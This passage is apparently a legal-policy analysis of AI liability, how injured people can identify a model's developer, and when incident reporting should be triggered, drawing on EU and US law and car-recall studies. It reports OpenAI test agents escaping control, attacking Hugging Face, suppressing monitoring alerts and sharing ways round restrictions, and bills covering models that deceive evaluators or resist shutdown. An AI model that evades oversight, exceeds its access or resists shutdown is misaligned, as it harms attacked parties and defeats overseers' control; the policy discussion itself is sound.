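Member states must have national laws implementing the Directive in force by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a law firm's tracker (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026), lists three countries that had adopted their laws: Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Eight more had published bills. One of these, Germany, passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

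At least four of the 27 member states have acted, and others may have since August. In a country that misses the deadline, people generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a company. They have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

Whether an injured person learns who made the system may also depend on the country. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has. A Danish court could perhaps demand a list showing which model version answered each customer. Finland's draft covers only existing evidence and rules out fines for companies that refuse to produce it.

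### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on a company's fault. It would have covered any damage that national law recognised, and both businesses and individuals could have used it.

For someone trying to find out who made a system, the main addition in the proposed AI Liability Directive was a right to evidence before suing. A person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could have asked its provider or deployer for evidence and, if refused, sought a court order. One of the Commission's stated aims was to help people identify who might be liable. The Product Liability Directive leaves evidence before trial, and evidence from companies that are not parties to the case, to national law.

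The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The right to evidence would probably not have covered the pharmacy's chat assistant, because the assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. It would not have helped DseWiki's moderator either, because anyone requesting evidence had to know which provider or deployer to ask.

### Finding an unknown defendant in the United States

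American plaintiffs can often sue without knowing the defendant's name. California lets them sue "Doe" defendants and substitute the real names later. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, names two OpenAI entities and "DOES 1-100" as defendants. If a plaintiff did not know a defendant's name at first, California courts normally treat the amended complaint as if it had been filed on the original date, though federal courts are often stricter.

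Plaintiffs need this device because, in California, not knowing the defendant's name does not normally pause the deadline for suing. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris Industries* (1994), the state's supreme court made a narrow exception for cases where the defendant intentionally conceals its identity. That exception might not cover a company whose agent simply left no name.

A Doe suit helps only if a third party can identify the defendant. Plaintiffs therefore subpoena intermediaries, such as internet providers and cloud hosts, for the name of the customer behind an IP address. Much of the DseWiki traffic came from a cloud service, and an American court could in principle have ordered that service to identify the account holder. This approach fails if the host has deleted its logs, if the agent used hijacked accounts, or if somebody ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Even when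 it succeeds, it identifies only the person who rented the computers, who may not be the developer.

Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, is broader than disclosure under Article 9. Lawyers can demand internal emails and question employees under oath. But discovery normally begins after somebody has sued, and California expressly forbids using its procedure for gathering evidence before a lawsuit to find out whom to sue. In Illinois, however, Supreme Court Rule 224 lets an injured person ask a court, before suing, to order discovery solely to identify who may be responsible. This is close to a right to learn who made the system, although the person still has to know who might have the answer.

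Market-share liability lets plaintiffs recover damages without identifying the maker. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, because she could not tell which one had made the pills. The California Supreme Court held that each company would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it could not have made them. The theory worked because every company sold essentially the same drug. Language models differ, and two of them may give opposite answers about whether a combination of medicines is safe, so a wrong answer from an unknown model is poor evidence against every developer. An agent that escaped from a test was never on sale, so there is no obvious market share to measure. Several states have rejected the theory even for drugs.

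### A customer and a pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy's chat assistant reached the market in January 2027. On 1 March it tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and the customer falls ill. The customer has a screenshot of the answer and a letter from the hospital, but knows only the pharmacy's name, not the developer's.

| Step | EU Directive | California state court |
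|---|---|---|
| Time limit for suing | Three years from when the customer knows, or should know, of the illness, the defect and a liable company; normally no later than ten years after the product reached the market | Normally two years from the injury, even if the customer doesn't know the developer's name |
| First move | Write to the pharmacy and ask who supplied the assistant | Sue the pharmacy and unnamed "Does" |
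| Learning the software firm's name | The pharmacy has one month to answer | The customer can send written questions ten days after serving the lawsuit, and the pharmacy has 30 days to answer |
| Learning the developer's name | Sue the software firm and ask the court to order disclosure; the Directive sets no deadline | Add the software firm to the case and repeat the questions, which takes about 40 days more |
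| Claiming from the developer | Sue it as the maker of a defective component | Replace a "Doe" with its name and serve it within three years of starting the case |

In California, the customer could learn the developer's name about three months after serving the pharmacy, if both companies answer on time. But companies often object to questions, and the pharmacy's terms of use may require private arbitration, where discovery is usually more limited.

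The European customer may learn the software firm's name sooner, without going to court. But the pharmacy could refuse to name the firm, arguing that it is not a distributor because it uses the assistant to provide a service and does not sell it. The customer could reply that the Directive covers supplying a product for use free of charge. If the pharmacy put its own brand on the assistant and presented itself as the maker, it would count as the manufacturer.

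The software firm could also argue that the customer is complaining about information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old law, that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. The customer could reasonably reply that the recitals recognise that software can cause damage when it runs, and a chat assistant generates its advice by running. No court has yet applied the new wording to such a case.

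The customer may win the European claim without ever learning which developer trained the model. The software firm is liable for the model's faults as well as its own, so the customer can collect full compensation from it. If the firm ignores an order to disclose the developer's name, the court may presume a defect, which helps the customer win but does not identify the developer. The need for compensation therefore justifies a right to the name of someone who can pay, and to the developer's name only when the other companies are insolvent, are not liable or cannot be found.

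### Two proposals for American law

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, offers the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute says American law has been inconsistent on this point. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause of it. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability.

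The bill would also make it hard for the developer of an open-weight model to blame whoever modified it. The developer would have to prove that the modification was substantial and caused the harm. It could not rely on changes that it should have known the release would enable.

Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after releasing a model, and a court could hold missing records against them. But these records help only once the developer is in court, and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell an injured person which model was involved. Joint liability reduces the problem, because a pharmacy that might have to pay the full amount has good reason to name the other companies. A one-month deadline like the one in Article 8 would give the injured person an answer without a lawsuit.

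In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for claims over foundation models. Under negligence law, a company pays if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is flexible enough for models with many uses and takes better account than the alternatives of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. He also identifies gaps in product liability, including models that a company uses only internally. Negligence is therefore a better fit than product liability for the case of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

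Negligence normally requires proof of what the company did wrong, and the company holds most of that evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something that closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. Hacking another company would be an obvious example. He would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Both changes would help Hugging Face more than the EU Directive would, but neither would help someone who did not know whose agent had attacked them.

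### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the company developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

The complaint revealed that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that nobody outside the company and the government could have known. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. California's confidential incident reports would probably not have revealed the others, since the state did not consider even the Hugging Face breach reportable.

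The attorney general obtained this number before he sued. His office can subpoena a company while investigating it, and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. An injured person has no such power. The complaint alleges that OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, but refused to give even the state detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

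Discovery may now reveal more about what OpenAI knew and when. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report says its own investigators found the link. Both accounts could be true, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach. Internal messages and sworn testimony could show whether anyone had understood the warning signs in May and June, which a short incident report probably would not.

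The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of profits, and the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. These remedies would not compensate everyone the agents affected, and DseWiki's moderator would probably have to bring a separate claim.

### Slow cases, secret settlements and candour

Lawsuits are a slow way to identify a developer or get a product fixed. California sued four months after the breach, even though it had the resources of a state and the defendant had already identified itself. Most people with a minor injury will never sue, because a lawyer would cost more than they could recover. Meanwhile, a faulty model can keep giving the same bad advice to other customers.

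Settlements can also hide what a lawsuit uncovers. Brooke Melton died in 2010 while driving a Chevrolet Cobalt, and her parents sued General Motors. Their lawyer's investigation revealed that the company had changed the design of the car's ignition switch without changing the part number. General Motors settled in 2013 on confidential terms and did not start recalling cars for the faulty switch until February 2014. The EU Directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but that requirement does not cover cases that settle.

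Ramakrishnan objects more fundamentally that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else can discover. He thinks lawsuits after the event are inadequate and can make this problem worse, so he wants government institutions or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly. The California case shows why a developer might worry. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as research the company had published on how hard capable models are to supervise. How much such fears reduce reporting in practice is a separate empirical question.

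This objection is weaker against a duty to disclose only the name. A pharmacy, a software firm or a developer could use its records to identify which model gave an answer, without investigating why the answer was wrong or admitting fault. Some companies would still resist, because the name might lead to a lawsuit. But they have the same reason to keep quiet under the present rules, which let them benefit from the injured person's ignorance.

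## Whether the duty should begin with a defect, a near miss or an injury

When the duty to report begins depends on what triggers it. In the invented pharmacy case, an update on 3 March introduced the fault, and on 9 April the developer heard that a customer had fallen ill. Suppose that on 20 March another customer got the same wrong answer, but a pharmacist spotted the mistake in time. If a defect triggers the duty, it could begin in March, as soon as the developer learned of the fault. If a near miss is enough, the duty would begin once the developer heard about the events of 20 March. If an injury is required, it would begin on 9 April.

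Recall law can require action over a defect alone, before any near miss or injury. Most of the AI reporting categories now in force apply only after a death, an injury or some other serious harm.

### What counts as a defect in a vehicle

The federal vehicle safety statute's definition of a defect is circular. It includes "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials", so the courts had to supply the meaning. Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, gave the definition that NHTSA still uses. General Motors had fitted 810,000 wheels of one design to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures, still fewer than one for every 500 wheels, if it had contacted every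 owner known to have reported a failure.

Leventhal, writing for the appeal court, defined a vehicle or part as defective when it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but the definition excludes failures from ordinary ageing and wear. He rejected General Motors' argument that a wheel was defective only if it failed within the load limits in the owner's manual. He also rejected the trial judge's view that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause.

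"Significant" here means more than trivial. The threshold depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. The government does not have to explain why the part fails. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, the government need only show a significant number of failures, and the manufacturer must then prove that owners abused their vehicles in ways it could not have foreseen. Some overloading was plainly foreseeable, since General Motors' lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", but loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, about twice its limit, was not. The court sent the case back for trial because some owners had overloaded their trucks heavily.

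A developer that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for medical advice is in much the same position as General Motors. The warning does not settle the matter if the developer knows that people ask for medical advice anyway. A user who spends hours devising prompts to defeat the safeguards is closer to the owner of the 12,000-pound truck. But developers expect such attempts too, and a court might decide that they are also foreseeable.

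A defect requires a recall only if it creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and two decisions from 1977 made that requirement easy to meet. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned a steering part in old Cadillacs. General Motors had sold six times as many replacements for these cars as for models from neighbouring years, and drivers lost control of the steering when the part broke. The court found the risk unreasonable, although the company pointed out that nobody had reported a death or injury, and its expert predicted only two injuries over the remaining life of about 40,000 cars.

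In the other case, badly fitted plugs in carburettors could come loose and start a fire under the bonnet. General Motors predicted no more than three further injuries. Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, replied that even an "exceedingly small" number was too many for a fault this dangerous, because the law exists to prevent injuries.

In nonbinding guidance, NHTSA (2016) applied these decisions to software. If the cause of a software hazard is known, the software is defective even if it has never failed on the road. If the cause is unknown, NHTSA looks at how often the software has failed, and gives that frequency less weight when the possible harm is more serious.

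The rules for household goods also distinguish a defect from a hazard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and finding* (2023), a defect becomes a "substantial product hazard" because of its pattern, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk or some similar factor. Another passage of the Code gives the example of a power tool that is defective because it is sold without adequate safety warnings, even though nobody has reported an injury.

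### Whether a language model can have a defect

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. So a bad answer, unlike a cracked wheel, does not show that anything has broken. The nearest precedent is *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (Starr, 1988), which concerned complaints that the rear wheels of the company's 1980 X-cars locked too early during braking and sent the cars into a spin. NHTSA was ready to classify more than 4,000 complaints as probable cases. But any car can skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road, and the brakes could lock with every component working as designed. The complaint was therefore that the cars skidded when drivers did not expect it. After 113 days of trial, the judge ruled for General Motors, and the appeal court agreed that the government had not proved a defect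 in the whole class of cars.

A language model's bad answers resemble skids. Every model gives some, and whether one occurs depends on the user's wording, the product maker's instructions and chance. A regulator that relied on users' complaints could lose for similar reasons, but better evidence would be available. A developer can put the same question to a model 10,000 times and count the bad answers, whereas General Motors could not send the same driver down the same wet road that often. NHTSA's guidance also cites the X-car case for comparing a vehicle's failure rate with those of its peers. A regulator could compare models by giving them the same questions.

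Leventhal, who dissented in part in the steering case, distinguished the "lemons" that any manufacturing process produces, a risk buyers accept, from a fault that runs through a whole class of cars. Every copy of a model version has the same parameters, so no single copy can be a lemon. But a hundred bad answers on unrelated subjects may each have a different cause, and they look more like the ordinary imperfection of the product. A defect is easier to recognise when the bad answers share a pattern, such as leaving out warnings about medicines whenever the user asks for a brief reply.

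### A harmful answer once in a million requests

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model handles 100 million requests a day and gives a harmful answer once in a million requests, or 100 times a day. An answer is harmful if following it could cause the user serious illness or other serious harm. The developer has stated publicly that the model always mentions known interactions when someone asks about combining medicines. The developer then releases an update.

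| Each day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 million | 100 million |
| Questions about combining medicines | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harmful answers on all subjects | 100 (1 in 1,000,000) | 80 (1 in 1,250,000) |
| Harmful answers about medicines | 10 (1 in 100,000) | 40 (1 in 25,000) |
| Answers about medicines that omit a promised warning, most of them about mild interactions | 200 (1 in 5,000) | 20,000 (1 in 50) |

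The update has made the model safer overall but more dangerous for people who take medicines. Whether the developer must report this depends on the legal test.

A rate test might require a report when harmful answers become at least 50% more common than in the previous version. Suppose they become 20% less common overall but four times as common for questions about medicines. The developer must report if the law counts medicines separately, but not if it counts all subjects together. Groups that are too broad let an improvement in one subject hide a fault in another. But if the groups are too narrow, some will reach the threshold by chance, since a subject that normally produces two harmful answers a day will often produce three.

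A severity test might require a report of any fault that could kill someone. Developers would then have to report both versions, along with every competing model that sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines. The regulator would learn about the danger but not that the update had made it worse. Vehicle law avoids this problem because severity matters only after somebody has established a defect.

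**A test of departure from stated behaviour** would require a report when the model stops doing what its developer has said it does. This test would detect the update most easily, because omitted warnings are far more common than harmful answers. In a trial of 5,000 questions about medicines, the developer should expect about one omission from the old version and 100 from the new one, but probably no harmful answers from either. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the developer would need about 75,000 questions for the new version and 300,000 for the old.

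The carburettor case offers some support for this approach, since Wright noted that the parts had never met General Motors' own standards for assembly. But a developer could avoid the test by promising less, and a model can do great harm while behaving as its developer said it would. For much the same reason, Leventhal refused in the wheels case to let the manufacturer's specifications decide what counted as a defect. The test would also catch trivial departures, such as a model using bullet points when its developer had promised plain paragraphs.

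The tests work better together. A departure from stated behaviour, or a rise in the failure rate for a recognised subject, could establish that the model has a defect. The severity of the possible harm could then determine whether the developer has to report it. This would follow the two steps of vehicle law, and it would require a report on the invented update but not on the bullet points. It would still miss a model that had always given dangerous advice at the same rate and whose developer had promised nothing. A regulator would need the comparison with competing models to cover that case.

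### Arguments for a narrow trigger

The strongest practical argument for waiting until harm occurs is the number of reports an earlier trigger could produce. If each harmful answer in the example counted as an incident, one developer would file 36,500 reports a year before the update. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unresolved whether repeated failures of one model should count as one incident or many. A defect report largely avoids this problem because it covers the whole pattern, just as a carmaker files one report for a defect in two million cars.

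Finding the harmful answers also takes a lot of work. Suppose an automated filter flags every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred would be genuine. A regulator with a few hundred staff could not check all the flags, so the developer would have to.

Large developers can afford to report defects more easily than small ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes chief executive Darren Kimura, who warned that competitors might not be able to absorb the costs of stricter rules as OpenAI can. OpenAI has described its new safeguards for training and testing as a source of "great cost and delays". Those costs come mainly from monitoring and security, however, and a short report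 about a fault the company has already found should cost much less. A law can also exempt small companies, as California's does by covering only developers that train very large models.

A broad trigger could also lead companies to test less, because a developer that does not look for faults has nothing to report. Companies might worry that the government will use their records against them in court, as it did with General Motors' internal documents in the X-car case. The company's test drivers had complained about the brakes in 1978, before the cars went on sale. But the tests had led General Motors to change the brakes, and it won the case. Developers have their own reason to test, because they lose customers if their models fail in public.

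A law can reduce the temptation further by requiring certain tests or, as the CPSC does, by treating a company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed. With either approach, a regulator would have to know which tests a careful developer should run, and for new kinds of failure perhaps nobody knows yet.

### Arguments for a broad trigger

If developers have to report incidents only after serious harm, the state will often know about them already. The police, hospitals or the press tend to learn of deaths and large cyberattacks without the developer's help. Hugging Face had told the police and the public about the July breach before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. This objection is weaker for harms that nobody connects with AI. If a customer falls ill after following a chatbot's advice, the hospital may record only a reaction to medicines, so a report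 from the developer would still give the state new information.

A harm threshold also makes the law depend on predictions or on luck. In the carburettor case, NHTSA decided around 1970 not to require a warning to owners, largely because General Motors forecast that failures would decline. The forecast proved wrong, and NHTSA did not order the warning until 1974. California law requires a similar forecast from developers, who must judge whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

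A lack of known injuries can mean that nobody has asked about them. Leventhal made this point about the Cadillacs. General Motors had known early on that the steering part was breaking unusually often, and it could have asked its dealers and customers what happened when the part broke. Instead it relied on the small number of complaints. He added that if the case had arisen when the cars were new, proof of the defect would have been enough to order a warning "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". AI models spend most of their time in use in that early period, because developers often replace them within a year or so.

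Near misses supply some of the missing evidence. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. A near miss can reveal as much about a fault as an injury does, and near misses are usually more common. But they are hard to define. Every harmful answer that a user ignores is a near miss in some sense, which brings back the problem of volume.

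A law could set two triggers. Developers would report a short list of serious events within days, whether or not anyone was hurt, and would send periodic totals for lesser failures, as large carmakers do every quarter. In the example, the regulator would get a prompt report about the medicines fault and a table counting the other harmful answers by subject. This seems better than either extreme, although the subjects would have to be agreed on first.

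### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills from the summer of 2026 would each widen the trigger beyond injury. None had become law by early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, has the longest list. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a listed event had occurred. The list includes:

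- a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist being shut down or gain access it should not have
- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success
- the discovery that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without being prompted to, if the developer believes this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety.

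None of these requires an injury, and some require only a test result. Moran's bill also has a near-miss clause. It applies when a listed event was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, and only luck, an outsider or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. A developer whose own safeguards prevented the event need not report it under this clause. That reduces the number of reports, but the regulator would not learn which safeguards had nearly failed.

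The bill could still produce a great many reports of deceptive or disobedient behaviour, because it sets no minimum level of seriousness for such behaviour. A coding agent that works around a blocked command to finish a task, for example, has arguably circumvented a safeguard. The bill excludes behaviour in a developer's test only if the test was designed to provoke it, the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly once in use.

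To encourage candour, the bill would keep the reports, and anything written solely to prepare them, out of court cases against the developer. It would also bar governments from using the information to penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. A plaintiff could still seek the original test results, so the bill would only partly remove the incentive to test less.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, stays closer to state law. It uses California's four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would count. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is arguable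 whether the term covers a model that briefly exceeds its permissions. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, even if nothing had gone wrong.

This wider federal trigger would replace the states' own triggers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that the bill is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, and would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive the federal reports.

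The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner, has the broadest definition of a safety incident but no duty to report one. It covers any event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could report such events to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, which would run a public database. NIST would also have to publish examples of what "materially increases" means, which California's law leaves open. Because reporting would be voluntary, the broad definition would put little burden on small developers, but companies could also hide incidents by not reporting them.

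The table shows how these triggers would apply to three cases if each law had been in force at the time and had covered the developer and model involved.

| Proposal | Faulty advice about medicines, one customer ill | Hugging Face breach | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Yes | Probably, because agents shared ways round their restrictions |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Probably, as a loss of control | Arguably, as a loss of control |
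| Secure A.I. Development Act | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, if the episode increased a listed risk |

Neither of the mandatory bills would cover the pharmacy case. They would require reports on models that escape or deceive, and on models that could help people build weapons, but not on a widely used product that gives dangerous advice because of an ordinary fault. Their triggers are wider than California's, but neither bill contains a general duty to report defects like the one carmakers have.

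All three bills belong to a Congress that ends on 3 January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or under evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor such models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

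The definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, in which agents took credentials, and the word "could" might extend it to some failed attacks. It would probably not cover DseWiki, because anyone can edit the site and the agents needed no confidential information to do so. It also would not cover a model that deceived its own developer without attacking anyone else. OpenAI was therefore proposing a trigger that fitted the breach it had already made public. It had not disclosed the DseWiki incident, which outside researchers revealed about two weeks after the proposal.

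Nathan Calvin of Encode has often criticised OpenAI but welcomed the specific request. He said that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

The request came late in the legislative session, which ended on 31 August, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. An ordinary bill passed in late August would not take effect until January 2027, so California's developers were still working under the original definition in early December.

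## Whether disclosure and recall duties have made products safer

A wider trigger would give regulators more reports, but it is justified only if the reports lead to fewer failures. A duty to report or recall can get faulty products repaired. It can also produce safety learning, in which later failures fall because the company, its competitors or a regulator used what a report revealed. Most measurements come from cars and personal data breaches, which have long public records. Car recalls seem to prevent some accidents, but researchers disagree about how much laws that only require disclosure have achieved.

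### What carmakers learn from their own recalls

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, asked whether companies learn more from voluntary recalls or from recalls the government imposes. Either answer is plausible, because a government order can prompt a complacent company to investigate properly, but it can also make managers defensive, so that they do the minimum.

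Haunschild and Rhee studied all recalls from 1966 to 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States, and related each company's past recalls to its later ones. Voluntary recalls reduced a company's later involuntary recalls more than mandated recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee think this is at least partly because companies learn less deeply from recalls they are forced to make. The pattern differed between carmakers with a broad range and specialists.

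The weakness of using involuntary recalls as the outcome is that a company may have fewer of them either because it builds better cars or because it has learned to act before NHTSA does. Acting earlier still helps drivers, who get the repair sooner, and there is some evidence that companies learn to do this. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, found that carmakers with more past recalls recalled cars sooner after discovering a defect. The distinction between voluntary and involuntary recalls can also be unclear. Tesla voluntarily recalled Autopilot, but only after NHTSA had investigated for more than two years.

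If the result holds for AI, a law that leaves developers to diagnose and report their own defects should produce more learning than one that relies on a regulator's orders. The first kind of law also causes delay, because it lets a company decide when it has a defect.

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, measured safety more directly. They followed 27 makes of car, accounting for about 95% of American passenger car sales, from 1995 to 2011. For each make and year, they divided the number of vehicles recalled by the previous year's sales. They looked at the make's reliability a year later, and at its injuries and recalls a year after that. The reliability scores came from a survey that asks buyers how many problems they had in the first 90 days. The injury figures excluded accidents the researchers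 could attribute to the driver.

Larger recalls preceded better reliability, fewer injuries and fewer later recalls, but the effects were modest relative to the size of the recalls. An increase in recall size equal to about four years' sales (one standard deviation in these data) was associated with 4 to 7 fewer injuries per million vehicles sold (the average was 70) and 0.3 to 0.4 fewer recalls a year (the average was about seven). The lower figures are the better guide to a typical make because they account for brand reputation.

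Kalaignanam and colleagues interpret this as learning because the reliability survey covered all of a make's new models, including those that had not been recalled. Makes that shared more of their parts and factories across models improved more. This is encouraging for AI because a developer often builds several models with similar data and training methods, and could apply a lesson from one to the rest. However, brands with the best reputations showed no clear improvement after a large recall. The researchers suggest that a good reputation protects a company from criticism and so weakens its motive to change.

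Chance could explain part of the result, because a make that has an unusually bad year will often do better afterwards even if nobody has learned anything. The study reduces this problem by comparing changes within each make and allowing for the previous year's change, but probably does not remove it. The injury data also miss most injuries, because they come from NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which records only fatal crashes.

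*Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, which examines food, describes earlier findings on recalls and learning as mixed. It suggests that knowing whether different sources of experience substitute for or reinforce one another might help explain them. In the food recalls it examines, the maker failed to produce what it designed, as when a batch is contaminated, whereas a car recall may involve either a bad part or a bad design. A fault in a language model is more like a bad design, because every copy has it, so lessons about cleaning up a production line may have little relevance to AI.

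### Accidents after a recall

The most direct estimate of how recalls affect road safety comes from Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* Their accident data did not follow the same drivers from year to year, so they grouped drivers by vehicle model and followed each group (a synthetic panel). When a model's recall rate rose by 10%, its accidents fell by 0.78% to 1.6%. In a 2005 working paper, Benitez-Silva and Bae had estimated a fall of around 2%.

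Some of the details are consistent with repairs causing the effect. The effect was larger for recalls classed as hazardous. It was strongest for accidents that injured someone and for vehicles more likely to have been at fault, and much weaker for accidents that only damaged property. Models whose owners had more of the repairs done also had fewer accidents in the following years.

The estimate that a 10% rise in recalls could prevent up to 1.6% of all accidents looks too large to be explained by repairs alone. When NHTSA investigated a national sample of crashes from 2005 to 2007, it judged that the vehicle was the critical reason for only about 2% of them. A worn tyre or weak brake may contribute to a crash without being its critical reason, so repairs might prevent more than that 2%. People who hear their car is dangerous may also drive it less, or more carefully, in which case the warning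 itself would have improved safety.

The Cato Institute's *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* is more sceptical, arguing that the car is seldom the cause of an accident. It puts the industry's spending on recalls and other corrections at well over $12 billion a year, or 1–3% of revenue, but that figure comes from total warranty costs and so includes much work unrelated to safety. Kalaignanam and colleagues mention another objection, that the extra driving to and from garages may cause accidents. A developer that updates a hosted model avoids that risk and most of the expense of garage repairs, though it must still develop and test the fix.

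Many recalled cars never get the repair, which limits what a recall can achieve. An NHTSA official told a conference that completion rates had ranged from 72.9% in 2018 to 52% in 2021, according to WardsAuto. Auto Innovators, a trade group for carmakers, gives an average of 83% for newer vehicles but only 44% for those between five and ten years old. Owners who get the repair may also be more careful and have fewer accidents even without it. A simple comparison of repaired and unrepaired cars would then overstate how much the repair reduces accidents.

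A regulator can raise repair rates by advertising. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (American Marketing Association, 2021) reports that in its first four quarters, NHTSA's online campaign "Safe Cars Save Lives" added an average of 20,712 repairs to each recall that did not involve airbags, and more to those that did. Public notice might also work for open-weight models, whose users have to replace their own copies.

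### Whether competitors learn too

A public report could help a whole industry if rivals checked their own products for the same fault. *Hiding in the Herd* found that carmakers' recalls come in clusters, with one company's recall setting off others soon afterwards. The later recalls may happen because rivals looked for the same problem, or because they had bought the same faulty part.

*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), the university's account of the research, attributes the clusters to carmakers timing their recalls, consciously or not, to limit the damage to their share price. Some wait until another company has gone first. These delayed recalls would have been necessary anyway, so the clusters are poor evidence that companies learn from each other's recalls, and they suggest that publicity can lead companies to delay. To test for learning, researchers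 would need to check whether a rival's later cars had fewer faults of the kind that the first company reported.

Competitors would also need to know what went wrong, but the public reports on Tesla's and Waymo's software recalls omitted the cause. A private report, like the one OpenAI made to a software company after the Hugging Face breach, can avoid this problem. A repair by that company could protect its other customers, including OpenAI's rivals, without anyone publishing the method.

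### Laws that only require disclosure

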